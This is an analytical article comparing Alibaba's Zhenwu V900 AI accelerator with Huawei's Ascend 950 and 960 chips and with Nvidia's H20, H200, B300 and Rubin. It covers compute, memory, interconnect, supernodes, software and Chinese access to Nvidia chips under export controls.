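The other candidate is the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei announced at the September conference. Huawei's rotating chairman Wang Tao said the chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*. Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in the same quarter. The Ascend 960 was also the obvious rival at the time, and The Straits Times published *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) on the morning of the announcement.

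"Ready" does not necessarily mean "on sale", though. Huawei plans to sell air-cooled 960 supernodes from the second quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones from the third. If Alibaba keeps to its schedule, the V900 could compete only with Huawei's 950s for its first few months on the market.

The 960DT is still the fairer comparison, since neither it nor the V900 was on sale in September. A customer planning a data centre for 2027 will also choose between these two.

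### The specifications side by side

| | Zhenwu V900 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 1.1–3.6 PFLOPS (estimate; best guess 2.1) | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | About 2–7 PFLOPS (estimate; best guess 4) | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 216 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | Not published | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s |
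| Interconnect, one way | Probably 0.6 TB/s, possibly 1.2 | 1.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s |
| Date | Mass production in first quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2026 | Large-scale supply from end of 2026 or early 2027 | Ready in first quarter of 2027 |

The V900's FP4 estimate simply doubles the FP8 one, which assumes that T-Head followed the usual ratio.

Huawei's stated speeds for both generations are the same as those Eric Xu gave in his 2025 conference keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He also said memory bandwidth would double, but the 960's 9.6 TB/s is 2.4 times the 950DT's figure (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). The keynote doesn't give a memory size for the 950PR, so the 128 GB figure comes from a roadmap table published by Tom's Hardware.

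The interconnect row needed some conversion. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s for the 950 and calls this 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C. That ratio implies about 0.8 TB/s for the 910C, which is its bandwidth in both directions combined. The 950's 2 TB/s must therefore cover both directions too, as Epoch AI concludes.

For the 960 generation, Xu gave only a total bandwidth of 34 PB/s (34,000 TB/s) for a SuperPoD with 15,488 chips. That is 2.2 TB/s per chip, the figure Tom's Hardware lists, or 1.1 TB/s one way. Xu also promised twice as many interconnect ports as on the 950. Since bandwidth per chip rises by only a tenth, each port would carry about half as much data, and the gain would be that each chip could reach more neighbours directly.

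Huawei is preparing a fifth chip, the 960PR, which is the prefill version of the 960. According to 李, it should reach 8 PFLOPS at FP4 and be ready in the third quarter of 2027. That is twice the speed Huawei planned in 2025 for the 960 generation, and above the highest estimate for the V900.

### Speed, memory and links

All the estimates of the V900's arithmetic speed are above the 950's 1 PFLOPS at FP8, and the best guess is about double that. The lowest estimate, 1.1 PFLOPS, is barely higher, but the V900 would be slower than the 950 only if T-Head switched number formats in both of its "three times" comparisons, which is unlikely.

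The same holds at 16 bits. Each 950DT in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet has 0.49 PFLOPS, while the V900's estimated range starts at about 0.5 PFLOPS, with a best guess of 1.1.

Estimates from three of the six starting points put the V900 above the 960DT's 2 PFLOPS (2.1, 2.7 and 3.6), and the other three put it below (1.1, 1.3 and 1.8). The best guess puts the V900 5% ahead, but the error from assuming that FP8 runs at exactly twice the speed of BF16 is about as large.

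The speed of the M890, the V900's predecessor, would settle whether the V900 is faster than the 960DT. If "three times" refers to peak speed in the same number format, the V900 is faster if the M890 exceeds 0.33 PFLOPS at 16 bits. An unsourced figure puts the M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS. That is well above the threshold if it is a dense speed, but if it is a sparse speed, the dense equivalent is 0.3 PFLOPS, which is just below it.

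Equal FP4 speeds would not make the two chips equally useful at FP4 either, because their 4-bit results may differ in accuracy. Huawei is adding its own 4-bit format, HiF4, to the 960, and Xu promised in a keynote that it would be more precise than rival FP4 formats. T-Head instead offers more choices of block size and scaling factor. A chip whose 4-bit results are too inaccurate for a given model has to run that model at FP8, at half the speed. Ranking the two chips' 4-bit accuracy would require independent tests.

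Memory capacity is the only measure for which both companies have published a plain figure. The V900 has 50% more memory than the Ascend 950DT and 25% less than the Ascend 960DT. Storing Qwen3.8-Max's weights at FP8 would take at least 12 V900s, 17 Ascend 950DTs or 9 Ascend 960DTs.

The V900's memory capacity gives a rough idea of its bandwidth. Nvidia's A100, which uses an old type of HBM, has 25 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of memory. At that ratio the V900 would have 5.4 TB/s, well above the 950DT. To match the 960DT it would need 44 GB/s per gigabyte, slightly more than the 42 of Nvidia's H20, whose memory is unusually fast for its capacity. The V900's bandwidth is therefore probably between those of the two Huawei chips, but it could be much lower if T-Head has switched to cheaper memory, as Huawei did for the 950PR.

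Memory bandwidth matters most for serving a chatbot. If each chip held 100 GB of weights, the 960DT could generate up to 96 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 40 for the 950DT. A V900 with 5.4 TB/s of bandwidth would generate up to 54. Even if the V900 is faster than the 960DT at arithmetic, it could easily be slower at producing answers.

Whether the V900 has a faster interconnect than Huawei's chips depends on whether Alibaba's figure of 1,200 GB/s counts both directions. If it does, as is probable, each V900 can send 600 GB/s and both Huawei generations are well ahead. If it counts only one direction, the V900 leads narrowly. These figures measure only how fast a chip can put data into the network, not how fast the data reaches a distant chip.

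### Announced figures can shrink

Huawei's figures for the 960DT are targets, and the company has fallen short of its targets before. It planned the 950PR with 128 GB of memory and 2 PFLOPS at FP4, but the Atlas 350, the accelerator card that carries the chip, went on sale with 112 GB and 1.56 PFLOPS. That is 12.5% less memory and 22% less speed. The speed may be lower because a card for an ordinary server usually has less power and cooling than a chip in a purpose-built cabinet.

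The cabinet version of the 950DT delivers 0.92 PFLOPS per chip at FP8 instead of the planned 1. Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB and the same 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB.

If the 960DT fell short by as much as the Atlas 350 did, it would have about 1.6 PFLOPS at FP8 and 252 GB of memory. The V900 would then be faster, by the best estimate, but would still have less memory.

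The 960DT may be hard to manufacture. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the same manufacturing process for the 950 and the 960, so the doubling in speed would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and bigger packages are harder to assemble. Huawei attributes the gain to what it calls the Tau law, a programme to cut the time chips spend both moving data and calculating.

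The V900's specifications could also be cut. T-Head's published figures did not change between May and September, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody outside Alibaba has a production chip to test. A 22% cut would lower the best estimate of the V900's performance from 2.1 PFLOPS to 1.6, level with the 960DT's reduced figure.

Planned dates can also move earlier. Huawei moved the 960DT from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first, a gain of three quarters, compared with the two that Alibaba gained with the V900. Under Huawei's 2025 schedule, the V900 would not have competed with the 960DT for most of 2027.

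### Supernodes

Huawei has long argued that comparing single chips is a mistake. It has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from about 300 a year earlier. The later systems are far larger, with speeds measured in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS), or thousands of PFLOPS.

| System | Chips | FP8 speed | Memory on the chips |
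|---|---|---|---|
| V900 supernode | More than 1,000 | About 2 EFLOPS (estimate) | 216 TB |
| Ascend 950, demonstration version | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | 147 TB |
| Ascend 950, full size | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB |
| Ascend 960, as planned in 2025 | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB |
| Ascend 960, as announced in 2026 | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | About 1,000 TB |

A V900 supernode would be roughly twice as fast as an Ascend 950 supernode of equal size, if the best guess is right. Huawei's lead comes from joining more chips. Its Ascend 960 supernode would have about four times the speed and five times the memory of Alibaba's. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei designed the 960 supernode to train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The supernode has about six times the 160 TB of memory needed to train a model that large.

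The 960 supernode is also the clearest case of Huawei scaling back its plans. In 2025 Xu promised a system with 15,488 chips by the end of 2027. The system Huawei announced a year later has about a quarter as many, though it is as fast as the full-size 950 SuperPoD with half the chips. Huawei also moved the date forward by one or two quarters, and a smaller system is easier to build and keep running.

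The full-size 950 system has not appeared in public either. ChinaTechNews reported in *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) that the version for an October conference in Jinan had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. According to the report, the supernode has 256 TB of unified memory. That is more than 1,024 of the 950DT chips can hold, so the figure presumably includes the memory of the ordinary processors working alongside them.

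According to Epoch AI, Huawei's network puts 64 chips in each rack, connects 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and joins eight such groups through another layer of switches. The 1,024-chip demonstration therefore does not include that last layer, which is the hardest to get right.

Epoch AI argues that nobody can judge systems of this size without knowing their pairwise and bisection bandwidth, which Huawei does not publish. Pairwise bandwidth is the speed at which one chip can send data to another, and bisection bandwidth is the speed at which one half of the system can send data to the other half.

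If each of the 4,096 chips in a 960 supernode can send 1.1 TB/s into the network, half the chips can send about 2,250 TB/s to the other half, provided the links between the halves can carry it all. If Huawei has fitted a quarter as many links there, the total falls to about 560 TB/s, or 0.28 TB/s per chip when all the traffic has to cross. The two designs would have the same number of chips, peak speed and advertised bandwidth per chip, but the first could train some models far faster.

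Huawei has released one detail that allows a rough check of how the 960 supernode's chips are connected. The supernode uses near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light right beside the chip instead of in a plug at the edge of the board. About 5,500 of these optical engines replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to 财经网. Each engine carries 7.2 terabits (0.9 TB) a second, so together they handle about 5,000 TB/s. If every link needs an engine at both ends, the links can carry 2,500 TB/s in each direction, while the chips can send 4,500 TB/s. On those assumptions, only a little over half of a chip's traffic can use optical links, and the rest must use short copper wires to neighbouring chips. That would be a sensible design, but each chip would be closer to some chips than to others.

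Xu's keynote also suggests that each chip does less work in a larger system. He forecast that the 8,192-chip 950DT system would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip 910C system, with 21 times as many chips. Each 950DT would therefore do about 20% less training work than each 910C, even though its peak speed is higher (1 PFLOPS at FP8, against 0.78 PFLOPS at 16 bits for the 910C). Some of the loss may come from calculations that still need 16 bits, at which the 950DT is slower.

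Alibaba's supernode avoids part of the problem because it is smaller. Alibaba promises full bandwidth among about a thousand chips, which would make its network more uniform than Huawei's. But the company hasn't published either of the two missing figures, so its promise is no easier to check.

### The million-chip cluster

Huawei says its newest architecture can make a million processors work as one computer. That would be a cluster of supernodes, since a million chips would fill about 244 of the 4,096-chip supernodes.

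According to 李, Huawei reaches such sizes by running several Clos networks in parallel and splitting each chip's connection among them. A single Clos network has two layers of switches, with every switch in the lower layer connected to every switch in the upper one, and can join 32,000 chips. With four parallel networks, each connection needs only a quarter of the speed, so a switch can serve four times as many connections. The maximum number of chips grows with the square of the number of connections per switch, so it rises 16-fold, to 512,000. 财经网 adds that a further wiring change raises the limit to a million.

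This makes Huawei's design limit of 512,000 nearly equal to Alibaba's 500,000. Huawei is also now deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design unit HiSilicon, said the size suits the models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters that he expects Chinese laboratories to train over the next two years. A single Chinese data-centre campus can also supply enough power for a cluster of this size. The largest Zhenwu clusters that Alibaba has described as being in use have 10,000 chips.

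The useful speed of such a cluster depends on its utilisation, the share of peak speed used for calculations the model needs. Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's network and computing business, said the company's interconnect raises utilisation from 20% to 35% in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If those chips were 960DTs, their combined peak would be 200 EFLOPS, and the useful speed would rise from 40 to 70 EFLOPS. A gain of that size would matter far more than the narrow gap in peak speed between the 960DT and the V900.

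Huawei's evidence for the rise in utilisation from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75, is thin. Its press text cites a simulation by the company's own Markov laboratory and gives a different factor, 2.75, for a cluster of supernodes with about 4,000 chips each instead of eight-chip servers.

According to the same text, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster. Completely removing a 40% overhead would make training 1.67 times as fast. A speedup of 1.75 times needs an overhead of at least 43%, and 2.75 times needs at least 64%. The 1.75 figure is just about believable as an upper limit, but the 2.75 figure requires a very poor baseline cluster. Measurements from the 256,000-chip system would be much better evidence than either figure.

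### Software

Huawei's software for programming its chips is behind Nvidia's but probably ahead of Alibaba's, at least for outside users. Epoch AI describes Huawei's platform, CANN, as years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which most AI developers know. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

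The Ascend 950 should be easier to program than its predecessors. Earlier Ascend chips supported only SIMD, in which one instruction applies to a whole block of numbers at once. This uses silicon efficiently but handles irregular tasks poorly. The 950 adds SIMT, which CUDA also uses, in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads at once. Huawei used scarce die area to add SIMT, even though it was making the dies smaller.

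Huawei says developers have trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start, and 5,200 people contribute to CANN's open-source code each month, according to 财经网. Most contributors come from outside the company. Eric Xu described the first results from training on the 950DT as pretty good. Epoch AI thinks adoption could become self-reinforcing, because Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips will find CANN's faults and help fix them. It also notes that those laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

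Huawei says in its press text that Ascend is the only Chinese platform that supports pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Alibaba said in November that its Qwen team was training its next model on T-Head chips, which suggests otherwise. Alibaba has an advantage here because it can adapt its models and chips to each other and needs good software mainly for its own work. That helps Qwen more than it helps a customer with a different model and code written for CUDA.

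### Other Chinese contenders

To be "the Chinese self-developed AI chip with the strongest computing performance", the V900 also has to outperform chips from designers other than Huawei. Cambricon, Biren and Baidu are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and the server makers Sugon and Lenovo showed supernodes in July, as China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported. Those supernodes don't by themselves disprove the V900's description, since joining more chips doesn't make any of them faster.

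In October, the Shanghai designer Iluvatar CoreX made a more direct challenge by demonstrating its Tiangai 300 against Nvidia's H200. The H200 has a peak of about 2 PFLOPS at FP8, so a chip that matched its arithmetic speed would be level with both the 960DT and the best guess for the V900. But fast memory or well-tuned software can also help a chip do well in a demonstration, so the Tiangai 300 can't be ranked against the 960DT or the V900 until Iluvatar publishes a dense peak speed.

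## The Nvidia chips China can get, and how the V900 compares

The English version of Alibaba's claim covers every AI chip in China, whoever designed it. For the claim to be true, the V900 has to beat Nvidia's chips too, or at least the ones that Chinese data centres have.

Two governments control that trade and neither publishes delivery figures, so the scale of each group below is approximate. This was the position in early December 2026:

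| Group | Chips | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and bought | H20s sold before April 2025, H200s delivered since August 2026, RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards | Hundreds of thousands of H20s, tens of thousands of H200s, a small fraction of the RTX PRO 5500s ordered |
| Permitted by Washington, but not bought or not let in | H20s since August 2025, H200s in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s |
| Banned, but rented abroad | Data-centre chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B300 | Unknown, probably large |
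| Banned, but smuggled | Blackwell servers, older H100s and H200s | Unknown |

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US limits, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. The new requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, or roughly 300,000 to 400,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 to $15,000 each.

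In August 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's quarterly results included no H20 sales to China and that the government had not yet published a regulation for the 15% share. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political conditions allowed.

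Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. That is roughly 4,000 chips, and at most 2.5% of the sales Nvidia had hoped for. The US licence was no longer the main obstacle. The large orders never came, partly for political reasons and partly because Chinese competitors had improved. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

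The H200 is a much better chip. President Trump said in late 2025, after a summit with President Xi, that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule put this into practice. The rule's TPP limit of 21,000 is equivalent to about 2.6 PFLOPS at FP8. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well within the rule's limits on both measures, while the B300 far exceeds them.

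The January rule also limited the H200 computing power Nvidia could ship to China to half of what it shipped to customers in the United States, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips first. H200s made in Taiwan by TSMC therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explained that Washington charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States. Collecting the money on import also avoided the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which had been a legal problem for the 15% share.

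### What Beijing let in

By May 2026 the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, the games and messaging company Tencent, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The list was still growing in July, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

Beijing was withholding import approval for the Nvidia chips. In July, Chinese officials told several companies, including Alibaba, that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. AsiaOne reported these terms in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information. The terms make sense as industrial policy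 because they allow some foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and favor domestic suppliers such as T-Head and Huawei for inference.

The first H200s arrived in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence allowed it up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

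By early November, about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne that cited two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in mainland China.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, whereas the 600,000 in the stockpile would cost $18 billion. Earlier sales would add few chips, since Nvidia had only just shipped its first H200s to China in late August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia may have booked some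 of the chips as sales to other countries, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

The mainland figure is easier to believe, because "several" companies with 10,000 chips each would have tens of thousands in total, which fits within 80,000.

Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast included none. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, told analysts that national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Beijing was already refusing most H200s, and that Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks it would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

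Nvidia has stopped adding to the supply, but the chips in Hong Kong remain. If there really are 600,000 of them, their combined peak FP8 speed equals that of about 565,000 V900s, based on the best estimate for the V900. These Nvidia chips may be the largest near-term competitor to Alibaba's chip, and Beijing could let them across the border at any time.

### The graphics card that needs no licence

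With the H200 so restricted, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent turned to a weaker Nvidia product, the new RTX PRO 5500 graphics card for workstations. They ordered more than 3 million of them, with a total list price of over $35 billion (BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)).

HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) reports that the card costs about $11,400 and has 84 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory used in gaming cards, instead of HBM. It ranks the card below both the H200 and the B300. If the card complies with the US limits by keeping its TPP under 4,800, it can reach at most 0.6 PFLOPS at FP8. A V900 would then have three or four times the computing power and two and a half times the memory.

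Nvidia can't make nearly enough RTX PRO 5500s to meet Chinese orders. In October it expected to fill 5% to 10% of them, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could fill at 1%, which would be only about 60,000 cards at list price. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they want, so $70 billion probably overstates real demand. Still, Alibaba was among the companies that placed orders, about a month after it called its own chip the most powerful in China.

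### Renting banned chips abroad

Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell data-centre chips to China, yet Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on them. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told the outlet's source that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. The report doesn't describe the signs, so the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

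The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's critics trace as much as 20% of its revenue to demand linked to China. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter ending in July, so 20% would be about $19 billion, eight times its licensed sales to China in the following quarter. The critics' figure is a maximum, and Jefferies' forecast presumably includes some customers who aren't Chinese. But even a fraction of either amount would make renting a far bigger source of Nvidia computing power for Chinese companies than the H200 licences.

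According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so a data centre reaches the 12-million-TPP threshold with 223 of them, slightly more than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several small sites, because the rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked and run as a whole.

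The rule hasn't ended the rentals yet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The government now says some of the earlier rentals were illegal, a position the law firm considers open to challenge.

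Rented chips matter for the race between Chinese and American AI models, but they aren't in China. Even if a company in Beijing uses a B300 in Malaysia every day, that chip doesn't count against the claim that the V900 is the most powerful chip in China, as that claim is normally read.

### Smuggling

Prices are the clearest recent evidence that smuggled chips are in China. AsiaOne reports that sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server by the end of October. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier.

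These are asking prices from a single unnamed person, and they don't prove that any particular sale took place. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* gives them some support, citing an October public tender result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, roughly $65,000. The server quote works out to 750,000 yuan per H200, including the rest of the machine. In both cases, mainland buyers face very high prices for a chip that is plentiful in Hong Kong.

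In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be several thousand chips, to China and other destinations.

A second kind of smuggling has emerged since the US licensed the H200. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chip had reached mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes. A chip that Nvidia shipped to Hong Kong under a US licence still needs Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, so some of these deliveries may have broken Chinese rules instead of American ones.

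Nobody has a reliable count of the Blackwell data-centre chips in mainland China. Their high prices suggest they are scarce, but there are probably more than a handful, because they have a going rate.

### The specifications side by side

The Nvidia speeds below are for dense data. Nvidia's headline figures are often higher. For example, its H200 datasheet lists a sparse speed of nearly 4 PFLOPS at FP8, which is twice the dense speed. Rubin, which follows Blackwell, is Nvidia's newest generation.

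| | H20 | H200 | Zhenwu V900 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | 0.30 | 1.98 | 1.1–3.6 (estimate; best guess 2.1) | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Not supported | Not supported | About 2–7 (estimate; best guess 4) | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Not published | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Interconnect, one way | 0.45 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | Probably 0.6 TB/s, possibly 1.2 | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
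| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 8,800–28,800 (estimate; best guess 16,800) | 54,000 | 140,000 |
| Can Nvidia sell it to China? | With a licence | With a licence, but it has stopped | – | No | No |

The V900 does arithmetic nearly four times as fast as the H20 by the lowest estimate, and seven times as fast by the best guess. It also has more than twice the memory.

Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 but gave it very fast memory, so the V900 is less certain to match it at decode. To equal the H20's 4 TB/s, the V900 would need 18.5 GB/s of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory. HBM normally provides well over that, and even the old type in Nvidia's A100 provides 25 GB/s per gigabyte. But Huawei's 950PR uses cheaper memory that provides only 12.5 GB/s per gigabyte. If T-Head made the same choice, the V900 would have 2.7 TB/s and would produce answers for a single user more slowly than the H20.

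The H200 is a much closer match for the V900. At FP8 it is almost exactly as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960DT, so three of the six V900 estimates are again above it and three below. The split is the same at 16 bits, where the H200 reaches 0.99 PFLOPS. The best guess is that the V900 is about 6% faster at FP8, but the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than 6%.

The V900 looks better on other measures. It has 53% more memory than the H200, so 12 V900s can hold the weights of Qwen3.8-Max at FP8, which would take 18 H200s. Its interconnect is faster whichever way Alibaba counts its bandwidth. The H200 has no FP4 mode. It can store weights at 4 bits to save memory, but it must expand them before calculating, so its arithmetic is no faster. If the V900 runs FP4 at twice its FP8 speed, it beats the H200 on 4-bit work even at the lowest estimate of its speed.

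The unknown is bandwidth again. With memory like the A100's, the V900 would have 5.4 TB/s, slightly more than the H200. With memory like the 950PR's, it would have little more than half as much as the H200. For a model with 80 GB of weights on each chip, which all of them can hold, the upper limits for a single user would be:

| Chip | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| V900, with memory like the 950PR's | 34 |
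| H20 | 50 |
| H200 | 60 |
| V900, with memory like the A100's | 68 |
| B300 | 100 |
| Rubin | 275 |

The V900's biggest advantage over the H200 is how many chips can work together. Nvidia's standard H200 server joins eight chips with fast links, for about 16 PFLOPS at FP8 and 1.1 TB of memory. Qwen3.8-Max doesn't fit in one server at FP8, so an operator has to spread it over three and send data between them through a slower network. A V900 supernode has more than 1,000 chips and about 2,100 PFLOPS, at a best guess. If T-Head's network performs as promised, a Chinese company training a very large model might well prefer the V900 even if each chip turns out somewhat slower than an H200.

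### How far ahead the B300 is

Epoch AI found that the B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, which is 13.5 PFLOPS divided by 2. The same sum for the V900 needs two assumptions, one about its speed at FP8 and one about how much faster it runs at FP4. If FP4 doubles the speed, as it does on the Ascend, the B300's lead is as follows:

| V900 speed at FP8 | V900 speed at FP4 | B300's lead at FP4 | B300's lead at FP8 |
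|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 PFLOPS (lowest) | 2.2 PFLOPS | 6.1 times | 4.1 times |
| 2.1 PFLOPS (best guess) | 4.2 PFLOPS | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 3.6 PFLOPS (highest) | 7.2 PFLOPS | 1.9 times | 1.25 times |

The B300's lead is larger at FP4 because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit arithmetic capacity, which makes its FP4 speed three times its FP8 speed instead of the usual two. T-Head could in principle have done the same with the V900. It could also have added FP4 mainly to save memory, with no gain in speed over FP8. In that case, the best guess is that the B300 would be 6.4 times as fast as the V900 at FP4.

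Developers still do much of their training at 8 or 16 bits, where the V900 would be about half as fast as a B300. That is a decent result for a Chinese chip, given that Huawei's 950 has less than a quarter of the B300's speed at FP8. Inference can make more use of FP4, where the gap between the V900 and the B300 is wider.

None of the estimates puts the V900 ahead of the B300 in either format. The B300 also has a third more memory, and its 8 TB/s of bandwidth would be hard for the V900 to match. Alibaba can again make up some of the difference by linking more chips. Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s has about 324 PFLOPS at FP8. A V900 supernode would have over six times as much, but it would use about 14 times as many chips and an unknown amount of electricity.

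By the time V900s are on sale, Rubin will have replaced the B300 as Nvidia's best chip. Rubin is roughly eight times as fast as the best guess for the V900, in both FP8 and FP4.

### What Nvidia's software adds

Nvidia has been developing CUDA, its programming platform, for almost two decades. Most AI researchers write their programs in general-purpose tools that run on Nvidia chips with little extra effort. Beneath those tools, Nvidia supplies fast kernels for common calculations, a library that manages the traffic between chips, and tools for diagnosing slow or incorrect programs. The owner of a new chip has to build or adapt all of this, and any gap makes programs run slower than the chip allows.

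If an H200 uses 40% of its peak speed for useful work during training, it delivers about 0.8 PFLOPS at FP8. To match that, a V900 would have to use 38% of its peak speed, based on the best guess for that peak. It would need 22% if its peak is 3.6 PFLOPS, and 72% if its peak is 1.1 PFLOPS, which is more than large training runs normally achieve on any hardware. Software can make an even bigger difference in inference. In Epoch AI's example, identical Nvidia hardware ran nearly five times as fast with better software, a larger gap than any between the V900 and the H200 in their specifications.

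Chip failures also disrupt training much more than inference. When a chip fails during inference, the operator loses the requests on that server and sends new ones elsewhere. In training, thousands of chips work in sync on the same calculation, so one failure usually stops them all, and the operator has to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

If each chip, with its cables and software, fails once in five years on average, something in a group of 10,000 chips will fail about every 4.4 hours. If each failure wipes out half an hour of work and restarting takes another half hour, about 80% of the time still goes into training. If the chips fail four times as often, that drops below 40%. A platform can therefore be good enough for inference but close to useless for a large training run.

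This fits DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025 to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. People in the industry blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training but kept using Ascend for inference.

The case is only indirect evidence about the V900, because it involved an older generation of another company's chips. Alibaba is also in a better position than DeepSeek was, because it designs both chips and models, and its Qwen team is already training on T-Head hardware.

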